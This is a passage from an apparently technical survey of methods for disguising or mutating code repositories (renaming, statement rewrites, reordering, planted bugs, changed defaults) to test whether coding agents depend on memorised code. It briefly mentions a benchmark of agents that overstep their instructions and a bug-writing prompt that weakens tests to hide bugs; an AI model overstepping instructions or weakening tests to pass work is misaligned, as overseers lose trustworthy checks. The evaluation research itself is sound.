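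Here *b*<sub>f</sub> is the original content of file *f* and *r′*<sub>f</sub> is its final content. In the example, the submission is the change to the `isinstance` line in `django/db/models/query.py`, and the benchmark's ordinary tests can run on it without renaming. When Levels 3 and 4 are on, the comparison also includes the tool's own rearrangements, so the submission contains changes the agent didn't make.

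Because the real code keeps its names, reflection, saved data, configuration files and hidden tests all work as before, which avoids most of the problems with search-and-replace. However, the translation can fail. If the agent has seen `LedgerSuite` and searches for `Ledg`, it finds nothing, because `Ledg` matches no word in the mapping and the real files contain only `Query`. A script that assembles a method name from pieces could fail in the same way.

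An agent that recognizes the original code despite the new names could also search for `QuerySet` directly. The real files still contain that name, so the search would succeed unless the translator blocked it, and Chen and colleagues don't describe such a block. In a physically renamed copy, the old class name would no longer be in the code.

### What kind of name to use

A replacement name can be a synonym, an unrelated but plausible word, or a meaningless token. For `get_page(items, number)`, these might be `fetch_sheet(entries, index)`, `load_parcel(goods, dock)` and `f17(a0, a1)`.

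CodeCocoon replaces names with synonyms. De Koning and colleagues give the examples of `add` becoming `sum` and `total` becoming `result`. They deliberately avoided unnatural changes, because code that no developer would write may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to memory. Synonyms keep the code almost as informative to a reader, but they also leave a model more to recognise, since a class whose name still describes the same job, with the same methods around it, may be easy to match to the original. Drăgoi's prompt for variables partly addresses this by forbidding new names that contain the old one, such as `newOwnerId` for `ownerId`, but the prompts for classes and methods have no such rule.

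Some of SchrodingerRepo's replacement names are near-synonyms, such as `storage_engine` for `db`, while others are believable but misleading, such as `Ledger` for the class `Query`. Someone who opens `ledger.py` might expect accounts and find code for querying a database. The renamed repository still looks like ordinary software, which matters if the agent is supposed to believe the codebase is real. But a misleading name may be worse for the reader than an uninformative one, and a later section discusses how much of the fall in scores comes from this.

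Meaningless tokens such as Guardsquare's `a0` do not mislead readers, and they remove the most information, so a reader has to work out what each function does from its body and the code that calls it. The tokens also make it obvious that somebody has processed the code, which makes them a poor choice for studying how agents behave.

Consistent renaming matters as well as the choice of new names. Developers reuse words, and a reader who knows what `Query` means can guess what `QuerySet` and `query_parser` are for. SchrodingerRepo preserves these relationships by replacing each word the same way everywhere, so an agent that works out what `Ledger` stands for can use that knowledge throughout the project. CodeCocoon gets suggestions for each class and method separately, so the three related names could become `Request`, `ResultCollection` and `lookup_parser`. Each may be a good synonym, but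 the names no longer share a word, which makes the code harder to learn for reasons unrelated to recall.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | CodeCocoon | SchrodingerRepo, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language in the published tests | Java | Python |
| What changes | The files | What the agent reads and types |
| Tools the agent can use | Any that work on ordinary files | Command line |
| Where new names come from | A language model's suggestions | A seeded replacement for each word |
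| How to reproduce a variant | Reuse the memory file | Reuse the seed |
| Likely failure | A missed reference | A mistranslated command or result |

The choice of language depends partly on how easily mistakes can be found under each approach. Most types in Java are declared, which helps a tool work out what a name refers to, and the compiler rejects most references to a name that no longer exists. A missed rename therefore tends to show up before any agent is given the project. In Python, a missing name often causes an error only when the line runs, so a physical rename would depend much more on test coverage. Leaving the Python files unchanged and translating the names avoids that risk.

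Translation errors are harder to notice because they happen during the agent's run. If a search wrongly returns nothing, the agent may run many more commands looking for the file, or give up. In the results, either outcome looks like dependence on familiar names, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. Anyone using this method should therefore read a sample of the translated commands and outputs, particularly from failed runs.

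Chen and colleagues argue that fixed variants can end up in training data, whereas theirs exist only while an agent is working. This is an advantage for a benchmark that people will reuse for years, but a limited one, because a physical renamer can also produce a fresh copy for each evaluation. With CodeCocoon, that would mean discarding the memory file and paying for another set of suggestions.

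The choice between a translator and physical renaming may depend on the agent's tools. Chen and colleagues tested their translator with mini-SWE-agent's command line, and they say that agents with editor features or code-aware search may need extra adaptation. Each additional tool is another way an original name could reach the agent. Drăgoi ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their usual tools on the renamed Java projects, and needed no translator because the files had been changed. Physical renaming is therefore safer for a conduct study, in which the agent should be free to look anywhere.

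## How are code structure, order and file layout changed?

Renaming doesn't change the order of a function's statements, which a model may have memorised. After renaming, `get_page` still consists of two checks, a slice and an error. To disguise it further, a tool has to rewrite statements, reorder definitions or rearrange files.

### Rewriting statements

To swap the branches of an `if` statement, a tool negates the condition:

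```python
# before
if page:
    return page
else:
    raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")

# after
if not (page):
    raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")
else:
    return page
```

A `for` loop can become a `while` loop that fetches each item itself:

```python
# before
for item in page:
    show(item)

# after
iterator_kx = iter(page)
while True:
    try:
        item = next(iterator_kx)
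    except StopIteration:
        break
    show(item)
```

Mahmud and colleagues add a random suffix to the iterator's name so it can't clash with an existing variable. Python allows a `for` loop to have an `else` block, which runs only if no `break` ended the loop early. For loops with an `else` block, the rewrite adds a variable that records whether a `break` occurred.

In Java, a tool can move an `else if` inside a plain `else`:

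```java
// before
if (number < 1) { reject(); }
else if (number > last) { showEmpty(); }
else { show(number); }

// after
if (number < 1) { reject(); }
else {
    if (number > last) { showEmpty(); }
    else { show(number); }
}
```

Drăgoi applies this rewrite and five others from De Koning and colleagues' tool to every Java source file in a project. The other five turn `for` loops into `while` loops, reverse `if` statements, swap the sides of equality tests, swap the sides of other comparisons, and write out increments such as `i++` in full.

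Other changes take a single line:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swap operands | `number < 1` | `1 > number` |
| Split a string | `"No results on this page"` | `"No resu" + "lts on this page"` |
| Insert dead code | (nothing) | `if False: total = 0` |
| Plant a decoy | (nothing) | `note = "EmptyPage"` |

If a string containing an error message is split, an agent that copies the message from the issue and searches for it won't find it. The decoy adds a false result to a search for `EmptyPage`.

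Mahmud and colleagues catalogue 14 transformations. They describe some as edits that developers routinely make and others as stress tests, but give only a few examples of each, so the classification of the rest below is a judgement.

| Kind | Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's edit | If Else Switcher | Swaps branches and negates the condition |
| | And Condition Splitter | Turns `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements |
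| | Comparison Swapper | Swaps the sides of `<`, `>`, `<=` or `>=` |
| | Commutative Operand Permuter | Reorders sums, products and similar operations |
| | Local Variable Renamer | Gives local variables synonyms |
| Stress test | For Loop Rewriting | Replaces `for` with an explicit iterator |
| | While Loop Unrolling | Writes out one round of a loop separately |
| | Double Negation Injector | Puts `not not` before a condition |
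| | String Literal Splitter | Breaks a string into two joined parts |
| | If True Wrapper | Puts a block inside a condition that always holds |
| | Try Except Injector | Catches errors and raises them again |
| | Dead Code Injector | Adds a block that never runs |
| | Dead String Assignment | Plants a string from the issue in an unused variable |
| | Dead Method Injection | Plants a do-nothing method named in the issue |

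The difficult part is deciding where a rewrite is safe. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is harmless for numbers but changes the result for strings, and Python code rarely declares the types of its variables. Mahmud and colleagues use a program that infers types, and skip any addition whose types it can't determine.

Even code that never runs can change what a program does. A Python function can call `locals()` to list its own variables, and an added unused variable would appear in that list. Adding a method to a class can also change behavior if a framework inspects the class's contents. The tool therefore skips classes built on such frameworks and functions that inspect their own variables. Such exceptions are rare enough not to matter in a ten-line exercise, but one variant of a repository can contain thousands of rewritten sites, so some are likely to occur.

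### Choosing what to change

Mahmud and colleagues' *variant sampler* decides which transformations to use and where. For each variant, it makes four random choices:

1. **Transformations:** it picks three of the 14, each with the same chance.
2. **Files:** for each transformation, it draws a probability between 0 and 1, then includes each source file with that probability. It never changes test files.
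3. **Sites:** in each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation could apply, rounded up.
4. **Keywords:** for the two transformations that plant decoys, it picks up to five method names or strings from the issue. The language model behind the agent under test extracts the candidates.

Suppose a project has 400 source files, and the sampler picks the branch swap and draws a probability of 0.1. It would include about 40 files, and in a file with ten suitable `if` statements it would rewrite seven. Because of the rounding, it rewrites every suitable site in a file with three or fewer. Another transformation in the same variant might apply to 300 files. The sampler's changes target a median of 6.9% of source lines on SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% on SWE-bench Pro, not counting the lines they add.

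Each variant uses three of the 14 transformations, two of which add decoys. About two in five variants include at least one of those two, because 144 of the 364 possible combinations do. In the published pseudocode, each decoy transformation is limited to ten files per keyword, so five keywords could put decoys in 50 files.

Each transformation always includes the files that the reference fix changes, regardless of the random choice of files and the limit. The agent has to find and edit these files, and because the inclusion probability averages one half, random selection alone would miss any given file about half the time. Many variants would then differ from the original only in code the agent didn't need to read. However, as with CodeCocoon, concentrating changes around the bug may reveal its location, especially when the inclusion probability is low.

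The sampler doesn't use the agent's results to look for more damaging variants. Mahmud and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measure as lower bounds on what a deliberate search for weaknesses could find.

They run the agent once on each of 20 variants, which is the most efficient use of 20 runs. Let σ² be the variance in the agent's true resolve rate from one variant to another, and ν the average variance between runs on the same variant. With *N* variants and *K* runs on each, for a total of *R* = *NK* runs, the variance of the estimated resolve rate is

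Var = (σ² + ν/*K*) / *N* = (*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

For a fixed *R*, this is smallest when *K* is 1. Four runs on each of five variants would give (4σ² + ν)/20 instead of (σ² + ν)/20, because repeated runs on one variant provide no new information about the others.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, they don't fix a seed, so anyone repeating the study would draw 20 new variants per task and check whether the average effect is the same.

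### Reordering definitions

Chen and colleagues change the order of functions, classes and methods within a file at Level 3 of SchrodingerRepo. In Python, some definitions must come before others, as in this invented class:

```python
class Pager:
    @property
    def size(self):                  # getter
        return self._size

    @size.setter
    def size(self, value):           # setter
        self._size = value

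    def count(self):
        return len(self.items) // self.size + 1

    def is_last(self, number):
        return number == self.count()
```

The line `@size.setter` runs while Python is building the class, so the `size` getter must already exist. The method `is_last` uses `count`, but only when `is_last` runs. By then the class is complete, so those two methods can go in either order.

Level 3 records such requirements in a *dependency graph*. Each definition is a node, with an arrow to any other definition that needs it at definition time. The tool looks for these dependencies in decorators such as `@size.setter`, default argument values, type annotations, parent classes and expressions in the class body. The graph for `Pager` has one arrow, from the getter to the setter, which rules out half of the 24 possible orders.

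The tool then finds a valid order by *randomised topological sorting*. In the simplest version, it repeatedly picks at random from the definitions whose requirements it has already placed:

1. The getter, `count` and `is_last` are available. It picks `is_last`.
2. The getter and `count` remain available. It picks the getter.
3. The setter is now available alongside `count`. It picks the setter.
4. It places `count` last.

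Chen and colleagues specify that every valid order should be equally likely, but this simple version would produce the order `count`, `is_last`, getter, setter one time in six instead of one in twelve. For a class this small, a tool could list all twelve orders and pick one at random.

Other statements stay where they are, and the tool moves nothing across them. If `Pager` set a constant between the setter and `count`, the tool could reorder only the two methods on each side of it, and the getter and setter could not move.

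Method order in a Java class normally has no effect on behaviour, so Drăgoi needs no dependency graph. His tool generates ten random orders for each class and keeps the one with the greatest *displacement*, the total distance that methods move from their original positions:

displacement = Σ |index(*m*<sub>i</sub>) − *i*|

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the method originally at position *i*, and index(*m*<sub>i</sub>) is its new position. For four methods A, B, C and D, the order B, A, D, C scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while C, D, A, B scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, the highest possible.

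Reordering can score high on displacement and still leave familiar passages intact. If the original order is A, B, C, D, then C, D, A, B keeps B directly after A and D directly after C, whereas D, C, B, A has the same score but reverses every pair. If a model recalls code by continuing a familiar passage, separating neighbours may matter more than moving them far. Neither tool's reordering changes the text inside a method, so a model that remembers a repair within one method could still recognise the code around it.

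### Rewriting the code around the bug

Level 4 of SchrodingerRepo rewrites the region of code most closely tied to the reference fix. The tool finds this region and prompts a language-model agent for a patch that puts it in a substantially different form without fixing the bug. Chen and colleagues prepare these patches in advance and apply them before the agent under test starts work.

For `get_page`, the result might be:

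```python
def get_page(items, number, per_page=20):
    """Return one page of items, counting pages from 1."""
    if number < 1:
        raise InvalidPage("Page number too low")
    remaining = items[per_page * (number - 1):]
    if len(remaining) == 0:
        raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")
    return remaining[:per_page]
```

The first page of an empty list still raises an error, but the line `if not page:`, which the developers changed, is gone.

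A language model might fix the bug by accident or break something else, so the tool runs the benchmark's tests on each candidate repository *V*. It accepts the candidate only if

Pass_to_Pass(*V*) = 1 and Fail_to_Pass(*V*) = 0

The first condition means that everything that worked before still works, and the second is meant to ensure that the bug remains. Level 3 candidates must pass the same check. Chen and colleagues don't say whether all the fail-to-pass tests must still fail when a task has several. If one failure is enough, a rewrite that fixes part of the bug could pass the check.

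The check also misses changes to any behaviour that the tests don't cover. With `per_page=0` and a non-empty list, the original `get_page` raises `EmptyPage`, but the version above returns an empty list. If no test uses a page size of zero, the tool would accept this version. Mahmud and colleagues' fixed rules are less likely to introduce this kind of error, but they also change the code much less.

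To save computing time, Chen and colleagues apply Level 3 only to the files that the reference fix changes, and Level 4 only to the code regions it involves.

### Moving, splitting and merging files

Liang and colleagues found that models could often name the file to fix from the issue alone. Changing the file layout would directly target this memory of file locations, but it would affect much more of the project than a local rewrite.

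| Change | What has to change with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file | Imports in files that use it, its own relative imports, and paths in settings | The code no longer finds data files stored beside it |
| Split a file | Imports in both parts and in files that use them | The parts import each other, and one runs before the other has finished loading |
| Merge files | Imports throughout the project, and names that clash | A function silently replaces another with the same name |
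| Rearrange packages | All of the above, plus build and test settings | In Java, a class loses access to code that only its old package may use |

The hidden tests and the reference fix also refer to the old layout. CodeCocoon's two-pass method should work here too if its memory file also records every move.

A perturbation tool that moves a function to a new file must also update the imports that depend on it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their instructions, includes 904 tasks in which an agent has to make these same changes, though not to disguise the repository. It uses only functions outside classes, since those can move without taking a class with them.

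Li and colleagues physically rearrange the file that needs fixing in a way that avoids most of the updates. They rename the file and put a package, a folder of Python code, with the old name in its place. The package's `__init__.py` file passes on everything from the renamed file. With invented new names, the result for `pagination.py` might look like this:

```text
before                  after
web/                    web/
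  pagination.py           pagination/
                            __init__.py     passes on the code in slices.py
                          slices.py         the real code
                          slices_alt.py     a fake with altered details
```

Code that imports `get_page` from `web.pagination` still works, so the tests don't need to change. The fake file resembles the real one, and an agent has to follow the import to find out which one the program uses. This suits a study of reasoning across files but works less well for hiding a project, because an agent that remembers `web/pagination` will find a folder of that name and a pointer to the real code.

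The method can also break tests that temporarily replace part of the code. If a test replaces `EmptyPage` in `web.pagination`, the function in `slices.py` still uses its own copy, and the test may fail even though the code is correct.

*AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws in AI agents' code, and includes a small test on altered repositories. For 20 tasks, the researchers moved the relevant file, updated imports and module paths, renamed functions, classes and local variables, and removed comments. Each altered repository had to start, pass a basic test and remain vulnerable to the known attack. The system succeeded in 71.7% of 60 runs on the original repositories and 68.3% on the altered ones. In four pairs of runs it succeeded only on the original, and in two only on the altered copy, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the researchers made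 all the changes together, the effect of moving the file alone is unknown.

SchrodingerRepo only translates paths, so folders get new names but keep their original arrangement. A model that has memorised the structure of Django's folder tree could still use that information. None of these studies splits or merges source files or reorganises packages, so there is little evidence about how much recalling the layout, rather than the names, helps an agent.

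### Measuring whether rewritten code is less familiar

A change in structure doesn't necessarily make code less familiar to a model. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CODECLEANER*, tested this for 11 kinds of change, which they call refactoring operators. Some match rewrites described above: swapping branches, converting loops, reordering methods and renaming identifiers. The others:

- loop over positions in a list instead of its items
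- shuffle the conditions joined by `and` or `or`
- switch names between styles, such as `new_data` and `newData`
- standardise quotation marks, spaces and brackets
- add the catch-all parameters `*args` and `**kwargs`
- add a decorator that measures running time or memory use
- copy inherited methods into a subclass

Some of these changes aren't safe everywhere. In `page is None or page.empty`, Python checks `page.empty` only if `page` isn't `None`, so reversing the conditions can crash the program. Mahmud and colleagues never reorder the operands of `and` or `or` for their catalogue, but Cao and colleagues don't describe a similar safeguard.

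One of two measures of the effect is overlap with The Stack, a large public collection of code used to train language models. A checker looks for 50-grams, sequences of 50 consecutive units of text, that also occur in The Stack, and the score is the share of non-blank characters that match. In a function from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 200 of 488 characters matched, or 41%. Changing the naming style of three variables cut the overlap to 21%, and then swapping one pair of branches cut it to zero.

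Across 384 Python methods, applying a single operator lowered the median overlap from 92% to between 48% and 63%. Applying all the operators together cut the average from 87% to 22%. A revised version, *CodeCleaner* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports a 75% drop in overlap and an average 19% fall in model performance.

The overlap measure can easily exaggerate how much a change reduces recall. Standardising quotation marks, spaces and brackets alone lowered the median to about 63%, though replacing double quotes with single quotes is unlikely to make a model forget a function it has memorised. The other operators' results include this standardising step.

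The other approach measures how predictable the code is to a model. *Perplexity* is high when a model finds a text surprising. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the earlier ones. A related score, *Min-20% Prob*, uses only the 20% of tokens that the model considered least likely. Cao and colleagues calculated its change for four code models released in 2023, on the 384 methods and on 324 classes from scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy. A positive number means that the code became less familiar.

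| Operator | Change on methods | Change on classes |
|---|---|---|
| Add measuring decorators | +0.50 | +0.28 |
| Rename identifiers | +0.35 | +0.28 |
| Switch naming style | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Add catch-all parameters | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Convert loops | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Swap branches | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Loop over positions | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Shuffle `and`/`or` conditions | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Standardise formatting | −0.05 | −0.03 |
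| Reorder methods | not tested | +0.06 |
| Copy inherited methods | not tested | −0.26 |

Standardising the formatting sharply reduced the overlap but made the code slightly more predictable. Changing the structure had little effect compared with renaming, even though Cao and colleagues renamed at most three variables in each class.

The high score for decorators is probably weak evidence about what the model can recall. Few methods have a decorator that measures their memory use, so the added line is surprising, and a score based on the least likely tokens is especially sensitive to it. The model may find the rest of the method as familiar as before. The same effect may raise the score for renaming, since an unusual synonym is also a surprising token. A better test would be to ask the model to continue or repair the altered code and check whether it still produces the developers' version.

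## What is gained by changing what the code does?

After a rename, a model that has memorised the repair `number > 1` only has to change it to `index > 1`. In the version of `get_page` that counts pages from 0, that repair is wrong whatever the variable is called, so recognising the project no longer gives the model the answer.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), where they changed the rules of familiar tasks. If a logic puzzle about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model can change the headphones back to dogs and solve the puzzle it has memorized. Numbering a programming language's list items from 1 instead of 0 is harder to undo. For example, subtracting one from every index would break dictionary lookups, because dictionary keys don't change.

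| Change | Short example | What a model could still reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a bug | `get_page` skips the first 20 items | The public version of the damaged line |
| Carry an issue over from another project | A bug with empty pages becomes a bug with empty search results | The public version of the damaged code |
| Change a default or convention | A sorting function puts the oldest post first | Where the code is and how it fits together |
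| Exchange two meanings | `len` prints and `print` measures length | Everything except those two functions |

### Planting a bug

A planted bug has no public issue or patch for a model to recall, but the model can still fix it by recalling the original code. Suppose somebody changes `start = (number - 1) * per_page` in `get_page` to `start = number * per_page`, so that page 1 shows what should be on page 2. The fix is to restore the original line, which was in the training data.

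Most large collections of planted bugs are meant mainly for training agents, and an agent can solve their tasks by restoring the public code. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created 50,137 tasks in 128 Python repositories for about $1,360. They had a language model insert errors into functions or rewrite functions from their descriptions, used a program to remove loops or change operators, combined several bugs into one task, and undid old pull requests. They kept only the changes that broke at least one passing test, which were about half. The public code passes those tests, so restoring it solves any of the tasks. Undoing a pull request does especially little to prevent recall, because it brings back a problem whose real fix is public.

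Later work mostly tries to make the bugs more realistic. *BugPilot* (2025) has an agent add a new feature and keeps the result if it breaks an existing test. These accidental bugs were harder for models to fix than bugs planted on purpose. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a bug-writing model on real fixes in reverse. With either method, an agent can still pass the old tests by restoring the old code.

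A planted bug can also be easy to find if it breaks a test that the agent can see, because running the test suite will reveal it. The bug-writing prompt in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) therefore calls for deleting or weakening the tests that would catch the bug, and forbids comments that mention it.

### Carrying an issue over from another project

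Similar programs tend to have similar bugs, so a real issue from one project can often be recreated in another. Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Mirror*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the original issue without tying it to its project.
2. An agent writes a test for the new project, which its current code should pass.
3. Another agent damages the code so that the test fails.
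4. A language model writes an issue describing the damage in the style of real bug reports.

The reference fix undoes the damage. The original project's patch no longer fits, but the new project's public code is still the answer, as it is with a planted bug. This method adds realism, because a user once reported a similar problem.

Attempts to produce a valid task this way often fail, even when the issues are well chosen. Wang and colleagues picked 400 promising issues by hand and got 184 valid tasks, with success rates ranging from 68% in Python to 28% in Rust. Three people then compared each task with its original issue. They reached a majority verdict on 177 tasks and judged 21 of those inconsistent with the issue, although all had passed the automatic checks.

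### Changing a default, worked through

To make the remembered code wrong, the mutation has to change what counts as correct. The following invented module belongs to the same web framework as `get_page`:

```python
# the public project
def sort_posts(posts, newest_first=True):
    """Sort posts by date, newest first by default."""
    return sorted(posts, key=lambda p: p.date, reverse=newest_first)

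def feed(posts):
    return sort_posts(posts)

def archive(posts):
    return sort_posts(posts, newest_first=False)

def front_page(posts):
    """Return the 20 newest posts, newest first."""
    return posts[:20]
```

The bug is in `front_page`, which never sorts the posts. The developers' fix is `return sort_posts(posts)[:20]`, which relies on the default order.

The mutation changes the default to `newest_first=False`. Two existing tests then fail:

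```python
def test_default_order():
    assert sort_posts([old, new]) == [new, old]

def test_feed():
    assert feed([old, new]) == [new, old]
```

They need different treatment. `test_default_order` checks the old convention, so its expected result has to become `[old, new]`. `test_feed` is still right, because a news feed should start with the newest post. It fails because `feed` relied on the old default, so the caller has to change and the test can stay. After these repairs, the variant looks like this:

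```python
# the perturbed variant
def sort_posts(posts, newest_first=False):
    """Sort posts by date, oldest first by default."""
    return sorted(posts, key=lambda p: p.date, reverse=newest_first)

def feed(posts):
    return sort_posts(posts, newest_first=True)

def archive(posts):
    return sort_posts(posts)

def front_page(posts):
    """Return the 20 newest posts, newest first."""
    return posts[:20]
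```

The documentation has to change wherever it mentions the default, including in tutorials and release notes. The issue's complaint that the front page isn't in date order can stay, but a remark such as "`sort_posts()` already gives the right order" would now mislead the agent and must be removed.

The hidden fail-to-pass test checks that `front_page([old, new])` returns `[new, old]`. The new reference fix is `return sort_posts(posts, newest_first=True)[:20]`. Before any agent sees the variant, its maker should run the tests on several versions, including one with the developers' original fix:

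| Change made to the variant | `test_default_order` (rewritten) | `test_feed` | `test_front_page` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Developers' original fix | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Original fix, with the old default restored | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| New reference fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the developers' fix passed everything, the mutation would have missed its target.

An agent that relies on recall would probably write `sort_posts(posts)[:20]` and put the oldest posts on the front page. This mistake doesn't prove recall, because an agent that had never seen the project might also assume that a blog sorts its newest posts first. Stronger evidence would be the agent changing the default back to `True`, or writing in its reasoning that the framework sorts newest first, after reading a docstring that contradicts this. Evaluators should read the first draft as well as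 the final patch, because an agent that tests its work may notice the wrong order and add the argument.

Whether the mistake appears depends partly on the prompt. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents searched a library before writing any code in 44% of trials at first, rising to 100% as prompts became more prescriptive. An agent that looks up `sort_posts` first will see the new default, so its code may not show what it remembers.

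### Making the new behaviour coherent

A planted bug takes less work to make than a new convention because nearly everything around it stays the same. *WitnessGym* (2026), for example, forbids its bug-writing agent to change tests, build files or public function signatures without special permission. When a convention changes, a caller that nobody updated may cause errors far from the edit. *CTE-Bench* (2026) points out that a wrong expectation about a changed service often shows up only several calls later, as a wrong balance or a missing file.

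Agents also copy neighbouring code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four recent Claude and GPT models add an endpoint (an address at which a program answers requests) to a small web application. The endpoint could be written in either of two acceptable styles, for example by returning an error code or raising an exception. When every existing endpoint used the style that the models didn't favour by default, the models followed it in 359 of 360 trials. They adopted the style 96% of the time when three examples of it were in files for the same kind of data, and 4% of the time when the three examples were in files for another kind.

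The prompt told the models to follow existing conventions, and both styles passed the tests, so this did not test recall. But it shows how an incomplete mutation could mislead an evaluator. If distant files follow the new convention and the files beside the bug still follow the old one, an agent may copy the old one because it is nearby. In the worked example, `feed` is a useful clue for the agent because it already passes `newest_first=True`.

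Software can generate much of the replacement material, but it can't determine what the project should do. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model changes constants and inputs, and a program runs the result to record the new expected values. This method suits questions about what code does, but in a repair task it can record a mistake as required behavior. For example, if the program ran after the default changed but before anyone repaired `feed`, it would record `[old, new]` as the correct feed.

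*CodeUpdateArena* (2024), which changes functions in seven Python packages, uses a safer order. It describes the new behaviour first, then writes the tests, and writes the code last, so the code can be checked against both. It accepts an implementation that passes at least 70% of the new tests and more of them than the old implementation. The comparison with the old implementation confirms that the tests can detect the change. The 70% threshold allows for faulty tests, but a benchmark has to fix or remove those, because a single wrong test would fail a correct patch.

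Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, checked their altered programming exercises in three ways. GPT-5 compared each new description with its solution, a program ran the new tests, and four experienced programmers reviewed every pair without seeing how any model had scored. An altered repository needs at least as much checking. Someone who understands the project should read the changed documentation, tests and callers together, since each can be reasonable alone and still contradict the others.

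### How much a changed requirement hurts

Zhang and colleagues changed one central piece of logic in each of 1,518 short exercises and rewrote the descriptions to match. On the harder set, BigCodeBench, accuracy fell by an average of 46% relative to the original score, compared with 5% when they only reworded the descriptions. On the easier set, MBPP+, accuracy fell by 12% with the changed logic and 0% with rewording alone. Reviewers judged 79% of the altered BigCodeBench exercises to be about as hard as the originals, and the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. Added difficulty therefore doesn't explain much of the fall, although the altered exercises also had new tests, unlike the reworded ones.

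It is less clear that the models were repeating old solutions. Zhang and colleagues measure how closely each answer resembles the original solution, but a correct answer would resemble it too, because the altered solution keeps most of the original's structure. Looking only at the place where the old and new answers differ, such as the missing `newest_first=True`, is more informative. The models were from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 families, which are now old, and the exercises involved single functions. *BenchChecker* (2026) mentions an experiment by Kong and colleagues on real Java bugs, which tested whether a model still produced the original patch after the code was heavily mutated.

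### Exchanging the meanings of familiar functions

The most extreme mutation keeps two familiar names and swaps what they do. Python allows this in one line:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After the Python line `len, print = print, len`, `print(x)` returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays `x`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put similar swaps before 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probability each model assigned to the original function body, which was now wrong, with the probability it assigned to a corrected one. Every model in the main test assigned the wrong body a higher probability every time, and in some families the larger models did so by a wider margin. When chat models chose between the two versions directly, Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time and GPT-4 less than 4% of the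 time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wu and colleagues used a fictional version of Python that counts list positions from 1. They first checked whether the models understood the rule, with questions such as what `"qrstu"[4]` returns (`t` instead of `u`). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did worse on programming tasks under the new rule than in ordinary Python.

These results describe models from 2023. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested newer ones with a small language similar to C. The models received the language's rules and had to work out the final values of a program's variables. In one version familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that `+` subtracted. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient script replaced the operators and keywords. These are the scores on short programs with the more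 detailed of two rule notations:

| Model | Ordinary rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The weakness is not universal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected. The notation also matters, as QwQ scored 71% on exchanged meanings with the other notation instead of 7%. Long programs remained difficult even for Gemini, which scored 69% under ordinary rules, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with exchanged meanings on machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines.

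In all these tests, the model was told about the change. An agent in a mutated repository has to discover the change itself. This makes the task harder in one way, but the agent can also run the code and see what happens.

### Skill or resistance to habit?

One objection is that such variants measure how well an agent resists habit rather than how well it programs. The table supports this objection, since o3-mini could follow new rules when the symbols were unfamiliar but lost about a third of its score when familiar symbols had the wrong meanings. A person who knows Python well would also make mistakes if `print` measured length.

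A mutation may also be difficult for reasons other than habit. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that models failed puzzles with a reordered alphabet because the puzzles required precise counting, which language models do badly. Counting pages from 0 could also cause extra errors for this reason. Reversing a yes-or-no default adds much less work, so a failure on it is easier to interpret.

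The reply to the objection is that real private code also breaks public conventions. Companies maintain old systems, choose their own defaults and wrap standard functions. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that agents usually write for the newest version of a library even when legacy code requires an older one. Checking what a function does before calling it is part of programming, and an agent that assumes the public default for `sort_posts` would make the same mistake in a company's codebase where the default differed for reasons unrelated to testing.

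This reply justifies some mutations better than others. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that popular libraries redefine built-in functions, but a team that exchanged `len` and `print` would be very unusual, so a score on that variant is little evidence of how well an agent does ordinary work. Agents will meet different sort orders and ways of reporting errors in practice, and the results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that current agents adapt well when nearby code shows the convention. The most useful mutation is therefore one that a real team might have chosen and that the agent can discover by reading the code it is about to use.

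## Is the variant still the same task, and is the original really hidden?

A semantic mutation changes the task on purpose, so whoever makes it has to decide what the new correct answer is. The other perturbations should keep the task the same and hide where it came from. A variant can do one without the other, so the two need separate checks.

### When two repositories count as the same

Two programs are *observationally equivalent* if nobody can tell them apart by running them. A semantics-preserving transformation *T* always produces an equivalent program. If obs(*P*, *x*) stands for everything that program *P* visibly does on input *x*, then

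obs(*T*(*P*), *x*) = obs(*P*, *x*) for every input *x*

In practice, researchers compare results on the project's test suite *S*:

result(*T*(*P*), *t*) = result(*P*, *t*) for every test *t* in *S*

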